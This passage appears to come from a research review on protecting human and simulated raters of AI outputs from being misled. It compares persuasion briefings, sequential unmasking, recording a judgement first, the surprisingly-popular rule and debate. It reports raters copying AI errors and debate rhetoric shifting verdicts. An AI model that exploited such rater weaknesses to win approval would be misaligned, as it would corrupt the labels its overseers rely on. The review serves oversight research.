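The human experiment was much less encouraging. Guo and colleagues randomly assigned 749 American adults to different briefings or to none, and each person rated 20 of the claims. The full briefing widened the gap by only 0.23 points on average, which could easily be due to chance. It widened the gap by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) for claims on topics people called unfamiliar, compared with 0.04 for familiar ones. The briefing did not make people more doubtful of true claims.

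The result for unfamiliar claims comes from a planned comparison and suggests the briefing may help naive overseers. But people reported their familiarity with the claims after reading the briefing, so the briefing could have affected those reports. People whose briefing covered the tactics were also less likely to finish the experiment (85% against 92%), so those who stayed may have been more motivated.

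The experiment provides little evidence about misinformed overseers, because GPT-4o wrote the false claims for the study and few participants could have held firm beliefs about them beforehand. People also gained, on average, less than a fifth as much as GPT-4o-mini did, which is a reason not to choose training for human raters based on results from simulated ones.

### Controlling what an examiner sees

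Forensic scientists often try instead to keep misleading information away from the person making the judgement. In an early study described in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements of the same prints after reading that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. A review cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* found evidence of confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

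In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror (2025) argues that this kind of bias also affects honest and experienced people, and that neither awareness nor willpower prevents it. A 2015 letter, *Context Management Toolbox*, had proposed a change in procedure instead, called linear sequential unmasking.

Under this procedure, a fingerprint examiner first studies the crime-scene print on its own and records its features, along with their own level of confidence. They see the suspect's print only afterward. They may then revise their first analysis within set limits, and *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that they must document any changes. The order matters because an examiner who has already seen a clear print from the suspect may find its features in an ambiguous smudge.

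An expanded version applies to other kinds of evidence. Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluating the validity of testimony* that experts should begin with the evidence that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. These criteria don't always settle the order. The researchers asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's statement about abuse. Nineteen would read the interview transcript, then watch the recording, then read the suspect's statement, while 16 would watch the recording before reading the transcript. Some considered the recording the most accurate evidence, and others worried that the child's visible emotions would influence them.

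A court will usually hear about a suspect's confession separately, so an examiner who lets it turn an unclear print into a match causes the court to count the same evidence twice. This is a problem even if, as some critics object, context makes forensic decisions more accurate. The prints probably do match if the suspect has confessed, but the court can already take the confession into account. Irrelevant information can lead examiners to accept less similarity as a match. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a mathematical model by Bill Thompson in which this can greatly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person.

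### Does the order make a difference?

Withholding information and delaying it can have different effects. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) compared the two in an experiment with 308 people, most of whom had no experience assessing offenders. Participants used a standard scale to estimate the risk that a fictional man convicted of rape would reoffend. The researchers then told all participants the correct result, a below-average risk, and asked them whether their own final assessment would be the same, higher or lower.

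One group received only the facts needed for the scale. Two other groups also read facts that made the man seem dangerous but did not affect his score, such as a lack of empathy for his victim. One of these groups read them before using the scale and the other read them after. In the first group, 48% gave a final assessment that differed from the correct result, compared with 76% of those who read the irrelevant facts before using the scale and 72% of those who read them after. Withholding the irrelevant facts therefore helped considerably, but delaying them made no clear difference.

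Even without the irrelevant facts, almost half of the participants departed from the scale, nearly always towards a higher risk. Oberlader and Verschuere note that people generally overestimate how often sexual offenders reoffend. Although withholding case details can prevent a new false belief, it can't remove one that an overseer already holds.

Oberlader and Verschuere answered their critics in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025). The critics objected that the forensic method would exclude irrelevant facts altogether, and that real examiners don't learn the correct score halfway through. The researchers replied that forensic psychologists often can't exclude such facts, because there is little guidance on what counts as relevant. They agreed that later studies should use experts and test the method's other parts, such as documenting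 changes.

There is also slight evidence that seeing the irrelevant facts later protects the first judgement. Among people who saw them early, 68% applied the scale correctly, compared with 79% of everyone who had not yet seen them. Oberlader and Verschuere did not test this difference, and the extra reading may simply have distracted people. If the effect is real, sequencing improves the score recorded first, but a final judgement made after seeing everything could lose that benefit.

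### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

In AI evaluation, the closest equivalent is to have raters record their own verdict and certainty before they see an AI's suggestion. Jain and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that this can reduce over-reliance by making people think about the question themselves.

Giving a first judgement before seeing an AI's answer doesn't seem to protect people completely from the AI's errors. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers and the participants in Glickman and Sharot's face task all did this, and the AI's errors still influenced them. Neither experiment included a group who skipped the first judgement, so judging first may still have reduced the AI's influence.

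The drift in the face task also shows that hiding the AI's answer to one question doesn't protect a rater who has seen its answers to the previous fifty. A company that wants independent labels could have raters finish a batch before showing them any AI output. If raters are judging the AI's output, the company could still ask them to answer the underlying question before they see it.

A first judgement can also influence later ones. Otgaar and colleagues describe an experiment in which students acted as jurors and gave a tentative verdict before their final one. Those who first said "innocent" tended to acquit, and those who first said "guilty" were more likely to convict. Recording an early verdict could therefore make Daniel more attached to a false belief. It could also turn Ruth's guess into an opinion, especially if the form gives her no way to record that she is guessing.

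Keeping both answers is useful even if the procedure doesn't make the final one more accurate. The company can use the first answers to test the AI and the second to measure its influence on the raters. It could then detect inflated scores like those Schroeder and colleagues found, without hiring a second group.

Ignoring the AI's answer would be wasteful if the only aim were to produce the most accurate label. A verdict that is right 87.7% of the time is useful evidence, unlike a confession in a fingerprint case. The company can add it after the raters have finished, as Jain and colleagues did when they combined the AI's confident verdicts with people's judgements of the other sentences.

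### Answers that are more popular than expected

A simple majority vote can't correct a false belief that most raters share. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed a way to recover the right answer when only a minority gives it. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give it. The method then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one more popular than people predicted.

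One of their example questions is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect most others to agree. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but also expect many others to say yes. As a result, "no" is more popular than expected.

The same method could work for the vaccine question. Suppose 100 raters know that the immune-overload claim is widely repeated. They think that about 90% of raters would endorse it if it were true, and that 60% would if it were false. The claim is false, so 60 raters endorse it and 40 reject it.

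Raters who think the claim is more likely to be true predict that more raters will endorse it. Someone who starts at even odds and leans towards the claim should give it a probability of 60%, and so expects 78% of raters to endorse it (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60%). Someone who leans against it should give it 20%, and so expects 66% to endorse it. The average prediction is about 73%, but only 60% endorse the claim. Rejection is therefore more popular than predicted, which makes it the answer under the rule.

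| Answer | Average prediction | Actual share | More popular than expected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | 73% | 60% | No |
| The claim is false | 27% | 40% | Yes |

The rule works here because every rater's prediction allows for the claim being either true or false, while the actual votes depend only on which it is. When the claim is false, the share of raters who endorse it is therefore lower than the average prediction. If raters like Daniel were 95% sure of the claim, they would predict about 89% agreement, widening the difference.

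The rule needs more raters than most labelling projects assign to each item. With five raters drawn from this population, it would be right 66% of the time, compared with 32% for a majority vote. With 101 raters, the rule would be right more than 99% of the time and a majority vote 2%. But the rule can discard correct majorities. If the claim were true and 90% of raters endorsed it, then with five raters a majority vote would be right 99% of the time and the rule only 92%.

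The rule also depends on raters estimating reasonably well what other people believe. Suppose 25 of 100 raters hold a false belief and predict that 30% will share it, while the other 75 predict 10%. The average prediction is 15%, so the false belief, at 25%, is more popular than expected and the rule chooses it, even though three quarters of the raters were right. This could easily happen with a belief that spreads in a community most raters never encounter.

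The rule can't create knowledge that the group lacks. If everyone guesses like Ruth, the votes and predictions will both be close to 50%, and small accidental differences will decide the result. If all the raters rely on the same mistaken chatbot, there may be no informed minority to find.

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions judged by dermatologists and the prices of artworks. It made about a fifth fewer errors than a simple majority vote. These questions all had known answers, as factual reward labels do, but raters may be worse at predicting how others will choose between two long chatbot replies. A company could test this by also asking raters to predict others' choices on a few hundred items with known answers.

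### Which remedies suit which failure

The table also includes direct correction, majority voting and debate, the remedies from earlier sections. "Tested" means researchers have tried the remedy on people in roughly that position, and "argued" means the case for it rests on theory or on evidence from a different situation.

| Remedy | Naive overseers | Misinformed overseers | When it may backfire |
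|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence without an AI verdict | Tested: helped new fact-checkers with difficult sentences | Argued | If the evidence itself is misleading |
| AI verdict with an explanation | Tested: helped when the AI was right | Argued | Tested: raters copied the AI's errors |
| Warning about AI errors | Argued | Tested only as prevention: fewer copied errors, by varying amounts | If raters can't tell which advice to reject |
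| Briefing on persuasion tactics | Tested: possible gain on unfamiliar claims | Argued | Tested: one model doubted true claims when it had no reminder |
| Withholding irrelevant facts | Tested: final assessments stayed closer to the correct score | Argued: prevents new false beliefs but leaves old ones | If the facts are relevant after all |
| Delaying irrelevant facts | Tested: no clear benefit to the final judgement | Argued | If the company discards the first judgement |
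| Judging before seeing AI advice | Tested: can reduce over-reliance | Argued | If the first answer becomes an anchor |
| Surprisingly popular rule | Argued: no help if everyone guesses | Tested on general questions: fewer errors than majority voting | If raters underestimate how common a false belief is |
| Majority vote | Argued: helps if raters are right more often than wrong | Argued: makes a shared error more certain | If most raters share the error |
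| Direct correction | Tested: fact-checks helped a good deal | Tested: fact-checks helped less | If it introduces people to a false claim |
| Debate | Tested: helped judges who could see verified quotations | Tested on few people: confident errors were corrected less often | Tested: rhetorical devices shifted verdicts |
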